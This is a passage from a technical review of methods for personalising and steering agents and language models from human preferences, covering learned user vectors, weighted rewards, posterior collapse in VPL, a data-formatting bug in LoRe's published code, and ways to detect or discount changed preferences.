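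A user who only changes the weights on features already in the model doesn't need the formula, because $z$ is the new weights. That removes the error in translating the reward, but the chosen policy may still not be the best one. When Sikchi and colleagues ran the search on the model's own version of the reward, which the features express exactly, the search still improved two of the models by about 10–15%. Training thousands of policies at once had apparently left some of them worse than nearby policies. Their most reliable search also had to return the robot to earlier states, which is difficult outside a simulator.

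*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin et al., 2026) improves the selection using only recorded data. Its example is a ring-shaped world in which most recordings lie near the inner edge. The standard formula gives most weight to matching the reward where there are many recordings, so it blurs a cross-shaped reward. The paper's method estimates which states each candidate policy would visit, gives those states more weight, and adjusts $z$ to raise the estimated reward. In the ring-shaped world, this method recovers the cross shape.

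On 16 simulated control tasks, changing only this step raised the average return of a forward-backward model from 592.5 to 627.2, or 6%. The average of the individual percentage gains was 10%, but two tasks, with gains of 52% and 36%, accounted for more than half of that. On eight harder navigation and manipulation tasks, the average success rate rose only from 0.45 to 0.47, and success rates fell on three of the mazes. Better selection therefore helps, but it can't fully make up for shortcomings in the features and policies.

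These models still have the limits of weighted sums. In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) point out that standard forward-backward models may learn only policies that always take the same action in a given state. Such policies are enough for any weighted sum, but not for goals such as visiting all states equally often. Their version also learns random policies, and it searches among them for the one that best meets the goal. In a toy world, they sampled 1,024 candidates for each of seven kinds of goal. The average score rose from 0.68 to 0.89, almost entirely because of goals that a weighted sum can't express, such as exploring evenly, where the score rose from 0.37 to 0.90.

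An average speed of 0.2 could be a goal of this kind, so the method could in principle let zero-shot models pursue targets. But the target would apply only to the average. In the toy world, the agent's first action determines where it stays for the rest of the run, so it explores evenly by going to a different place on each run. A robot that met a moderate noise target in the same way would be silent on some nights and loud on others.

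Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, avoid this by searching for a repertoire of behaviours. They divide behaviours into a grid of 50 by 50 cells, using measurements such as how often each foot touches the ground. They then try different values of $z$ and keep the best-performing behaviour for each cell. A steady (5, 5) gait would have its own cell and compete only with similar gaits, so the two extremes couldn't replace it. The user could then select it by its measurements, as with a target.

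On 18 simulated tasks, searching over $z$ produced better repertoires than searching over the parameters of ordinary policy networks. The difference was largest where rewards were rare, because the ordinary searches found almost nothing there. Each search took 200,000 trial runs, so engineers would have to do it in simulation before the user makes a request. Searching over $z$ also can't find a gait the model never learned.

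### Language models steered by weights

A language model can use the same kind of profile, with weights on qualities such as helpfulness and brevity. Engineers can include the weights in the prompt during training, so that the model learns to answer differently when the weights change. As with MODULI's gaps, it is unclear how well the model will handle weightings missing from training.

Another approach combines separately trained models. Fine-tuning usually maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model's probabilities $p_0$. For two qualities with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the ideal result gives an answer $y$ the probability

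$$p_w(y) \propto p_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{w_1 r_1(y) + w_2 r_2(y)}{\beta}\right) \propto p_1(y)^{w_1}\, p_2(y)^{w_2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the ideal models for each quality alone, and the weights add up to 1. Engineers could therefore train one model for helpfulness and one for brevity, then combine their probabilities using any weights the user chooses later. Suppose the brevity model gives a short answer a probability of 80% and a long one 20%, and the helpfulness model does the reverse. With a weight of 0.75 on brevity, the combined model gives the short answer a probability of 67%. In practice, the program would have to combine the probabilities one word at a time. This is only an approximation, because the best next word depends on how the answer will continue.

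Random sampling makes the geometric limit less strict. For example, if three answers score (10, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 10) and are equally likely under the original model, then with equal weights and $\beta = 1$ the balanced answer has a probability of 23%. The user will sometimes see it, but no weighting makes it the most likely answer. It can become the most likely if the original model favoured balanced answers strongly enough.

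The score for one quality can also reward something that another score penalizes. Chen and colleagues found that people rated longer answers higher, so a helpfulness score learned from such ratings may partly reward length. Suppose the helpfulness score equals the quality of the content plus half a point per sentence, and the brevity score subtracts one point per sentence. Each extra sentence then changes the total reward by half the helpfulness weight minus the brevity weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a sentence that adds nothing still earns 0.05 points, so the user gets padding despite the weight on brevity. Engineers can detect this by changing one weight at a time and measuring every quality, including length, not just the one whose weight they changed.

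Complete overlap causes a different problem. Autonomy and deference, two traits of the language-model agent described earlier, are opposites, so an agent with high targets for both must visibly miss at least one. With equal weights instead of targets, the two rewards always add up to the same total, so the profile gives the agent no reason to prefer asking the user a question over staying silent. The user may think both traits strongly influence the agent, when neither affects what it does.

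## Learning the dimensions on which people differ

Attributes, targets and weights all require someone to choose the scales in advance. When nobody can, a system can infer the scales from many people's comparisons. It looks for a few hidden qualities that would explain why people chose different clips from the same pair, then uses a new person's answers to estimate how much that person likes or dislikes each quality. These estimates form the user vector. Opposite tastes cancel out when answers are pooled, so most of these methods need answers labelled by person, though the label can be a code number instead of a name.

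### Reward features

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give each user $h$ a reward that is a weighted sum. They worked with chatbot answers, but for a clip $\tau$ the formula would be

$$r_h(\tau) = w_{h,1}\,\phi_1(\tau) + w_{h,2}\,\phi_2(\tau) + \dots + w_{h,d}\,\phi_d(\tau)$$

This looks like the weighted sum of objectives in the previous section, except that nobody chooses the objectives. Instead, a network learns the features $\phi$ and each rater's weights together, using the Bradley-Terry loss. For a new user, the system freezes the features and fits only the weights. Fitting them is ordinary logistic regression, which is quick and can't get stuck in a poor local optimum.

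Suppose that training on walking clips has produced two unnamed features. A new user compares 20 pairs in which the first clip is one point higher on feature 1 and the clips are equal on feature 2. The user chooses the first clip 15 times, so the weight on feature 1 is ln(15/5), or 1.10. In 20 more pairs, the first clip is one point higher on feature 2 only, and the user chooses it 4 times, so the weight on feature 2 is ln(4/16), or −1.39. The system can now predict the user's choices in kinds of comparison the user has never seen. If one clip is two points higher than another on feature 1 and one point higher on feature 2, its lead is 2 × 1.10 − 1.39 = 0.81, and the system predicts that the user will choose it 69% of the time. Real pairs usually differ on every feature, so the regression finds the weights that best fit all the answers together. Even after 40 answers, the weights in this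 example have standard errors of about 0.5.

Barreto and colleagues tested the model on invented users. They wrote 13 measures of a chatbot answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and defined each user by whether they liked or disliked each measure, which gives 8,192 possible users. The model received the users' choices but not the measures. Given 10 choices from each of 500 new users, it predicted their other choices correctly about 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, did no better than chance when given the same 10 choices in a prompt.

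Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to each user didn't help either. It did about as well as ignoring the user, which suggests that a network trained on pooled answers doesn't learn the features on which people differ. Thirty answers were enough for the reward-feature model to adapt well, and further answers added little. But the invented users never contradicted themselves, so real people would probably have to answer more questions.

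For a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues simulated users with existing reward models, each of which reflects the preferences of some group of real people. They trained on all but one of these and treated the remaining one as a new user who gave 50 answers. Their model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. However, they had kept only comparisons on which at least three of the 8 or 10 reward models disagreed with the majority, so the test covered only contentious ones.

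### More answers or more people

An engineer who can afford a fixed number of comparisons has to choose between asking a few people many questions and asking many people a few. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound that helps with this choice. Suppose $m$ raters each answer $n$ comparisons, and the loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a given model's loss on the collected answers differs from its loss over the whole population by at most

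$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[\,g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\,\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Here $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies among one rater's answers, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from rater to rater. Only the first is divided by $n$, so more answers per rater can't remove the second.

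With $V_{\text{within}} = 0.04$, $V_{\text{between}} = 0.01$ and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.156 for 20 raters who give 10 answers each. Unlimited answers from the same 20 raters only lower it to 0.148, because even perfect knowledge of these raters doesn't show how other people would answer. With 200 raters who give one answer each, the total number of answers is still 200, but the bound is 0.050.

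The system needs several answers from each rater to estimate that rater's weights. Once each person gives enough answers, the practical advice is to recruit as many people as possible. Following the formula literally would mean asking each person only one question, but the formula only limits the gap between performance on the collected data and performance in the population, and both could be poor.

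It also matters who the raters are. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) shows that the users' weights must cover every direction in the space of features that could change which option is best for somebody. Suppose one rater has weights (1, 0) on two features and another has (−1, 0). They disagree about almost everything, but neither cares about feature 2, so the system can't learn what feature 2 is from their answers. Adding a rater with weights (1, 1) solves this. Similarly, if half of the walker's raters love speed, half hate it, and none care about softness, the system can learn about speed but not about softness.

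Kang proves that if the condition holds, a simple learner that always acts on its current estimate loses only a limited amount in total, however long it runs. If the condition fails, the total loss of any learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. The theorems cover a fixed set of returning users, not newcomers, and assume that each user's favourite option beats the runner-up by some minimum margin. In a simulation with a population of 10 users that met the condition, the losses levelled off as predicted. The simulation doesn't show how much worse the losses would be with a less diverse population.

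### User vectors that the model ignores

Poddar and colleagues introduced another approach, Variational Preference Learning (VPL), in 2024. VPL trains an encoder network to map a user's comparisons to the user vector $z$, instead of fitting weights by regression. A second network, the decoder, takes $z$ and an item and returns a reward. The decoder doesn't have to use a weighted sum, so it can represent more complicated differences between people.

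The encoder gives a bell curve for each entry of the vector, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and training draws $z$ from these curves. The objective rewards accurate predictions of the user's choices, but subtracts $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from a standard bell curve. For each entry, the penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

An entry with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25 adds 0.82 to the penalty, and one with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 adds nothing. The penalty is meant to stop the vector from memorising each user's answers. But training can also bring it to zero by giving every user the same standard curve, if the decoder can work without the vector. The model is then an ordinary pooled reward model with random numbers as an extra input. This failure, called posterior collapse, was already known in other models with the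 same design, and Kim and Kim (2026) found it in VPL in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

A strong penalty doesn't seem to be the main cause. Kim and Kim tried values of $\beta$ from 0.0000003 to 0.00003, and on one dataset VPL collapsed at the smallest value but not at the larger ones. They suggest that noisy comparisons make the vector unreliable during training, while the decoder can predict many choices from the text of the answers alone. The decoder then learns to predict without the vector, after which even a tiny penalty can make the vector collapse.

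Kim and Kim tested VPL's encoder by reversing all of a user's answers and encoding them again. When VPL worked, the means changed sign and the variances stayed the same, as expected for a user with opposite tastes whose answers are equally informative. When it had collapsed, neither changed. The test used descriptions of pets and two types of user, who agreed that birds were best and rabbits worst but disagreed about cats and dogs. VPL passed when it was built on a language model with 3 billion parameters, where its accuracy was 99.7%, and failed with one of 8 billion, where its accuracy was 75.3%.

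Their remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), makes this test part of the training. For every user, it creates an imaginary user who gives the opposite answers. It adds a penalty unless the two users' means point in opposite directions and their log-variances point in the same direction. SPL also reshapes the bell curves into more flexible distributions, using separate inputs for information that reverses when the answers do and information that doesn't. The decoder also adjusts how much it relies on each user's vector.

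Kim and Kim compared the methods on chatbot answers. Each simulated user cared about one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, and GPT-4's ratings for that quality determined the user's choices. The table shows how often each method predicted the choices correctly:

| | Two types of user, 3B | Two types, 8B | Four types, 3B | Four types, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 62.3% | 62.6% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
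| VPL | 62.4% | 62.7% | 57.0% | 57.1% |
| SPL | 63.3% | 63.7% | 61.6% | 62.2% |

With four types of user, VPL collapsed at every value of $\beta$, and SPL never did. With two types, VPL didn't collapse in these runs. About 90% of the entries in its vector varied between users, but its predictions were hardly better than the pooled model's. So a vector can vary between users without being useful. Passing the swap test doesn't prove that a vector is useful either, because any encoder that adds up the differences between chosen and rejected answers produces a vector that changes sign when the answers are reversed.

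The bell curves can also represent uncertainty about a user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* combines the curves from a user's separate answers, giving more weight to the narrower ones. If one answer puts the user at 1 with a variance of 1, and another at 3 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is 1.4 with a variance of 0.8. The method then gives more weight to the shared reward functions whose curves lie closest to the user's.

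However, the variance would also be 0.8 if the second answer had put the user at −3, in conflict with the first. The variance depends on how many answers there are and how informative each one looks, not on whether they agree. A user's mixed tastes show up only indirectly, if the weights are spread over several reward functions.

### How much personal difference real data contain

Most of these results come from simulated users, whose differences the researchers had built in. Evidence from real people is less encouraging.

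*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts an idea from recommender systems. It treats users' rewards as a table with a row for each user and a column for every possible chatbot answer, and assumes that each row is a weighted average of a few basic rows. Because the table would have far too many columns, a network computes the basic rewards from the text. On PRISM, a collection of conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe, given only about four comparisons from each new user, predicted 71% of these users' choices, compared with 61% for a pooled model.

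That result is unreliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that LoRe's published code formatted the chosen answer as plain text and the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the chosen answer by its punctuation. According to correspondence with LoRe's developers, this bug affected the published accuracies. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, accuracy in their runs fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the ready-made reward model that LoRe starts from.

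Their own method splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part:

$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves a single model for everyone, so the drop in accuracy measures what personalisation contributes. The weights can also be negative, which matters when people have opposite tastes. With one basic reward, LoRe has to rank all items in the same order for every user, and it was right 51% of the time on simulated users. The new method reached 89%, also with one basic reward. LoRe caught up when it had two, since one can be the reverse of the other.

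On Community Alignment, another collection of real people's comparisons, the new method was 3 points more accurate than the ready-made reward model, and LoRe was 3 points less accurate. LoRe had mostly memorised its training data, with 99.5% accuracy there and 61% on new comparisons. But the new method's whole advantage came from the shared part, since removing the personal parts changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The 200 users had typically answered about 225 comparisons each, and the result was the same for those with the most answers. For new users, personalising after five answers made predictions 1.2 points less accurate, and with up to 50 answers it never beat the shared weights. Personalisation gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

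Eldagla and colleagues checked whether their method could have found differences between people if they existed. With simulated users, predictions based on a user's own weights were 40 points more accurate than predictions based on another user's. When they added an artificial disagreement to PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Differences as strong as these would probably have shown up, but weaker ones might not have. Even among the simulated users, the method matched only about half to their own tastes.

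The problem may also lie in the features. LoRe and the new method both started from the frozen internal features of a reward model trained on pooled preferences, much like the features that Barreto and colleagues found useless for adapting to individuals. If those features lack information about what people disagree on, no choice of weights could recover it. The checks with artificial differences can't rule this out, because Eldagla and colleagues defined those differences using the same features.

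The results show that a personalised model should have to beat the part of it that is shared across users before anyone relies on it, but they don't show that people want the same things. Kang cites a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues in which models without personalisation often did as well as or better than personalised ones. All of this evidence comes from text, so it is unclear whether tastes in robot movement are easier to detect.

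### Whether people can read the dimensions

The comparisons don't determine the individual features, which weakens Barreto and colleagues' suggestion that each learned feature can be interpreted as a criterion that people use. Feature 1 may not correspond to something like "softness" that users could adjust by hand. In the earlier example, the user had weights of 1.10 and −1.39 on features 1 and 2. If we replaced the features with their sum and their difference, and changed the weights to −0.145 and 1.245, every clip would get exactly the same reward as before. No number of comparisons could therefore show which pair of features is the right one.

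Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only quantities that this kind of change does not affect, such as the complete direction that the population prefers. They compared this direction with 11 named concepts, including confidence and formatting. For each concept, they had a language model write pairs of answers that differed in that concept, and used the average difference between the answers' features as the concept's direction. The population's direction matched seven concepts better than random directions would, but the matches were weak.

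The concepts' directions also depended on which language model wrote the examples. For six concepts with examples from two models, the average similarity between the two directions was 0.67, where 1 means the same direction. For "repetition" it was −0.25, so the two directions were partly opposed, although both sets of examples looked correct. Using a different model to write the examples could therefore reverse a label such as "this user likes repetition".

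For a walking robot, one could show people clips from the two ends of a learned dimension and ask how they differ. If people agreed on the answer, the dimension could become a named attribute with a slider. If they didn't, the user vector could still predict choices, but users would have to correct it by answering more comparisons, since they couldn't tell which number to change.

### From predicted choices to behaviour

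A user vector is only useful for steering if the agent behaves differently because of it. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, tested this on simulated driving, a reaching arm, a humanoid, and a robot arm in a kitchen. Their method, P3L, can work without knowing who gave which answer:

1. An encoder learns to summarise each trajectory as a list of numbers, without using any preferences.
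2. For every comparison, the program subtracts the loser's list from the winner's.
3. Principal component analysis finds the few directions along which these differences vary most. The program keeps each direction and its reverse, since people may like either.
4. A new user answers some comparisons, and the directions that predict these answers better get more weight.
5. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise the resulting reward.

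P3L doesn't switch to a new user zero-shot. It builds a reward for that user quickly, but its fifth step is to train a policy on that reward, which took 10 million simulated steps for the humanoid. A policy that accepts new weights without retraining, like those in the previous section, could in principle replace this step, but Kalra and colleagues didn't try that.

The third step also has a weakness, because reversing an answer only changes the sign of the difference, and principal component analysis treats a difference and its reverse almost alike. The directions therefore mainly reflect how the clips vary rather than how people disagree. If the clips varied mostly in speed, the first direction would be speed even if nobody cared about it. A second version of P3L uses the annotators' identities to train the encoder, so that trajectories preferred by the same person get similar summaries.

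In the kitchen, each simulated user wanted one particular task done, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. New users answered 15 comparisons when there were two possible tasks, 90 when there were three and 180 when there were four. Each cell gives the percentage of choices that the method predicted correctly, followed by the percentage of attempts in which the trained policy did what the user wanted:

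| | Pooled reward model | VPL | P3L, anonymous | P3L, with identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks | 50, 27 | 50, 36 | 90, 33 | 100, 83 |
| Three tasks | 53, 18 | 51, 13 | 83, 24 | 84, 80 |
| Four tasks | 55, 0 | 52, 10 | 72, 5 | 78, 66 |

Anonymous P3L predicted choices far better than VPL, whose accuracy was close to chance, but its policies did worse than VPL's with two tasks and with four. With three tasks, the two versions of P3L were almost equally accurate, but one version's policies succeeded more than three times as often as the other's. On the reaching task, anonymous P3L beat the pooled model on both measures, with 93.5% accuracy against 54.7% and a policy score of 28.6 against 16.7. On the humanoid, it was more accurate by less than two percentage points.

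Accuracy can mislead because it counts every comparison equally, whereas training pushes a policy towards whatever gets the highest reward. Suppose a reward model ranks ten clips perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. It gets 9 of the 45 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 80%, but an agent that maximises that reward will choose the worst of the ten behaviours. Training can also lead the policy to movements unlike any in the comparisons, where the reward model's accuracy is unknown.

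In the driving task, one simulated user cared only about avoiding collisions. Anonymous P3L predicted this user's choices more accurately than the pooled model (73% against 65%), but its policy performed worse, scoring −20.5 against −6.3, where 0 means no collisions. Kalra and colleagues suspect that the data contained too little variety in collisions. Anyone building a system that personalises behaviour should therefore test the policy itself, especially for users whose main concern is something that rarely happens in the data.

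Choosing among finished candidates is less risky than training a policy. Barreto and colleagues used their model to pick the best of up to 40 chatbot answers for each invented user. Its picks beat the pooled model's more often as the number of candidates grew. AlignDiff's planner also chooses among candidates, so it could use a user vector by scoring each plan with that user's reward.

### Carrying preferences to a new task

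*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends what a system has learned to new tasks, whereas the methods described so far extend it to new people. People tend to prefer efficient, steady movement whether a robot is opening a door or closing a drawer, so a system shouldn't need to relearn this preference for each task.

PrefO2O learns from 100 human comparisons on each of a few source tasks, usually two or three. On a new task, it reuses an encoder that summarises trajectories, a reward model that scores the summaries, and a map of the differences between compared trajectories. The robot generates its own pairs of trajectories on the new task, and the program labels each pair by matching it with similar source pairs on the map. If 90% of the matching pairs' weight is on "first is better", the new pair gets that label with a confidence of 0.9. The program lowers this confidence if the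 new pair is unlike anything on the map. These labels refine the reward model while reinforcement learning trains the policy.

In simulated manipulation and walking tasks, PrefO2O matched or beat methods that received correct preference labels for the new task. When the source tasks used a different robot, PrefO2O's success rate fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points. Wang and colleagues call the method zero-shot because nobody labels comparisons on the new task, but the robot still has to practise that task.

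PrefO2O has no user vector, so it transfers the preferences its annotators shared but not their differences. If all the source comparisons came from one person, the same method might carry that person's tastes to a new task. But the experiments measured only task completion or the standard walking reward, so they can't show whether a preference for soft footsteps would transfer.

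## Detecting and following a change in preference

AlignDiff relies on users to enter a new profile when their preferences change. A system that infers the profile from comparisons has to detect changes from users' answers, complaints or circumstances, because users may never say that they have changed their minds. It also has to avoid mistaking careless answers for changes in preference.

Data on how often everyday preferences change are scarce. *HorizonBench* collected some from 160 people over 13 weeks. Participants described a new experience they had planned and rated, on a seven-point scale, six preferences it might affect. They rated the same preferences again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 such experiences, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points.

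How much of this is real change depends on how noisy the ratings are. Noise alone would produce this pattern after only a few percent of events if each rating has an independent random error of about one point, but after a quarter or more if the typical error is 1.5 points.

### Separating a changed view from a noisy answer

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight listed features, such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions, usually about two days apart, with 60 comparisons in each. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered each time so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats.

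On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the question. That is a lot, since someone who tossed a coin for every answer would depart from their most common answer only about 34 to 38% of the time over six to ten repeats. Answers were steadiest when seven of the eight features favoured one patient, and less steady when the features were evenly divided.

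Keswani and colleagues take the link between instability and difficulty as a sign that the instability isn't just random noise. But random noise would produce the same link, because the Bradley-Terry model also predicts more contradictions when two options have similar scores.

The study's second measure looks for changes in how people decide. For each participant, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to every session, with a weight for each feature, and checked how often the models from different sessions made the same prediction about 10,000 random pairs of patients. They then divided participants at the median of each measure:

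| | Models agree across sessions | Models disagree across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unsteady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

In principle, comparing a person's answers and models over time separates noise from change. If their answers vary but their models stay similar, they are probably weighing the same things each time and finding the questions hard. If they answer the six repeated questions the same way but their models differ, they may have changed how they decide.

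In practice, the two measures are strongly correlated (0.65). Each model is based on only about 60 answers, so a person who answers erratically will produce different models from one session to the next even if their view never changes. The largest group, whose answers were unsteady and whose models differed between sessions, could therefore consist of people who changed their minds, people who were careless, or both.

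Time provides better evidence, because noise alone wouldn't make models from distant sessions disagree more than models from neighbouring ones. They did disagree more, but the correlation between agreement and elapsed time was only −0.12. A measure of how far the feature weights had shifted adds up the squared changes between consecutive sessions, so it can only rise, even when the fitted weights are just fluctuating around a constant value. Its steep rise with each session in the largest group, with a correlation of 0.74, is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks.

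People with steady answers gradually relied more on the feature that mattered most to them. A system should follow this change if they had settled on a view, but not if they were tired and had stopped reading the other seven features. Their choices would be the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that a system needs people's reasons as well as their choices.

However, the reasons people give can be inaccurate. At the end of the study, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. Those with the steadiest answers used few features but reported that more had mattered. A walker's user might similarly explain a new preference by mentioning noise and safety when only speed affected their choices.

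The study's design would also permit a more direct test for a change in preference. Suppose a user chooses the fast gait over the slow one 80% of the time. Two of that user's answers to the same question will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, whether they are ten minutes or ten days apart. If the user later chooses the slow gait 80% of the time, answers from the same day will still disagree 32% of the time, but an answer from before the change will disagree with one from after it 68% of the time. More disagreement between days than within a day is therefore evidence of change. Keswani and colleagues asked each repeated question twice per session, but their measure of steadiness combines repeats within a session with repeats across sessions.

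This test works well for reversals but badly for mild changes. If the user goes from choosing the fast gait 80% of the time to 60%, the excess is only 4 percentage points. Comparing the shares before and after is more sensitive, but the difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 40 answers in each period. Few users would answer the same question 80 times, so a practical system has to combine evidence from many different questions, and it will still detect small changes late or not at all.

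Participants with unstable preferences were also harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model for each participant, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the group that was unstable on both measures than in the group that was stable on both. The difference was 5 points for a single language model trained on everyone's answers.

Most of this gap doesn't seem to come from drift. For the unstable group, the regression for models trained on the first session implies an error of about 27% on the tenth later question and 31% on the 240th. The increase suggests the models were going out of date, but most of the error was already there at the tenth question. However, the sessions covered little more than a week, and drift could matter more over months.

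### When the standard of judgement moves

People's standards can also shift within minutes while they watch an agent learn. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) analysed data from 50 people who guided agents through three simple video games. Each person watched for five or ten minutes and continuously rated the agent's behaviour from −1 to 1. They found that nearly identical-looking stretches of play from different times often had very different ratings.

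Ji and Chen's explanation is that people at first reward an agent just for trying, and later expect it to succeed. This is plausible, but a viewer who reacts late or stops paying attention would also rate identical behaviour differently. The clearest examples come from one evaluator, and Ji and Chen don't test whether the ratings moved in the direction their explanation predicts.

To correct for this, they compare ratings only within five-second windows. An evaluator might give exploring 0.5 and standing still 0.1 at the start, but −0.1 and −0.5 ten minutes later. A model trained on the raw ratings would learn that standing still early on (0.1) was better than exploring later (−0.1). Within each window, however, exploring has the higher rating. Each window contains ten ratings, which gives 45 comparisons, and the program treats two ratings as a tie if they differ by less than 5% of the range.

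Removing the windows made the trained agents worse. This is stronger evidence of a moving standard than the matching clips are, because purely random errors would affect distant comparisons no more than close ones. The method beat a model trained on raw ratings in all three games when it used the 15 evaluators who had scored highest on cognitive tests, but it did slightly worse than that model in one game when it used all 50.

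The method corrects for an evaluator who becomes stricter, but not for one whose preferences change. If the evaluator later preferred standing still to exploring, the late windows would contradict the early ones, and training would average the two. With the walker, too, a user who grows used to a smooth gait may rate every clip lower than before but still rank the clips in the same order, so the profile shouldn't change.

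### Giving old comparisons less weight

A system can follow a change without detecting it by giving recent answers more weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this for language models with NS-DPO, a method whose first version appeared in 2024. It extends direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The underlying loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with one extra factor:

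$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_i')}}$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_i'$ are the scores of the winner and loser of comparison $i$, $t_i$ is the time of the comparison, and $T$ is the current time. The newest comparison, from time $T - 1$, has a weight of 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison 20 steps older has a weight of $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, and one 50 steps older about 0.08. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives the ordinary loss.

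A smaller factor makes the system adapt faster, but its estimates become noisier because they depend on fewer answers. The table assumes a long history with one comparison per step. The last column gives the number of equally weighted answers that would produce an equally precise estimate.

| Factor | Weight of a comparison 20 steps older | New answers' share of the weight, 10 steps after a change | Equivalent number of answers |
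|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 89% | 9 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 40% | 39 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 10% | 199 |

With a factor of 0.95, a user who reversed their preference ten answers ago would still get the old gait, because the answers from before the reversal hold 60% of the weight. With 0.80 they would get the new gait, but three or four careless answers in a row could also switch the gait for a user whose preference hadn't changed.

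Son and colleagues derive a factor that balances the two errors in a simplified setting:

$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B}{d\,T}}$$

$B$ is a limit on how far the preference weights move in total, $d$ is the number of features and $T$ is the number of time steps. With five features, 100 steps and $B = 1.25$, the formula gives 0.95. Quadrupling $B$ gives 0.90. Their guarantee covers both sudden and gradual changes, but halving the bound on the error takes sixteen times as many comparisons. An engineer also has to know $B$ in advance, but doesn't know how much a user's preferences will move.

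The experiments simulated changes in preference. In the largest set, one existing reward model labelled pairs of chatbot answers for the earlier time steps, and another, which often disagreed with it, labelled pairs for the later ones. These experiments tested whether Llama 2, a language model from 2023, would learn the later preferences. If the change comes at step 81 of 100, only 20% of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, but they carry 65% of the weight if a comparison's weight is multiplied by 0.95 for each step back in time.

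NS-DPO did up to 20 percentage points better than methods that ignore time, with the largest gains when the change was recent and affected most pairs. NS-DPO did about as well as the ordinary method when the change affected 70% of pairs or fewer, or when there was no change. In another test, the labels moved gradually from American survey opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for the ordinary method. Adding the date to the prompt instead of discounting made little difference.

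In their tests on helpfulness and safety, Son and colleagues used the time of the change to set the discount factor, so that comparisons from before the change had a weight of at most 1%. A change at step 51 gives a factor of 0.91, and one at step 81 gives 0.76. These tests therefore show how well discounting works for somebody who already knows when the preference changed. In a simpler simulation, the final accuracy was about the same for factors from 0.5 to 0.9, but that data had 20 comparisons per step, which is far more than one user would give.

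Discounting old comparisons also weakens what the system has learned about preferences that haven't changed. If a user now wants the walker to move slowly but still look human, the old comparisons are misleading about speed but still correct about humanness. If the system discounts them, the user may have to teach it about humanness again.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, try to forget only the part that is out of date. Their system chooses which of several chatbot answers to show a user and predicts how the user will rate it. It records how much evidence it has about each combination of features. When a prediction is worse than usual for that user, the system lowers its confidence in the combination of features involved and leaves the rest alone. It then tries more answers about which it is uncertain. The measure of how badly predictions are going is a running average:

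$$\text{new average} = 0.3 \times \text{old average} + 0.7 \times \text{latest error}$$

If the average prediction error is 0.1 and the user gives 0.2 to an answer predicted to get 0.8, the average rises to 0.45. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy therefore describe a detection delay of a single interaction. But a careless rating has the same effect. If the next prediction is off by only 0.1, the average falls back to about 0.21, so a false alarm leads to little more than some unnecessary experimenting. The system lowered its confidence after about 40% of interactions, so this is more a routine adjustment than a way to distinguish changed preferences from noise.

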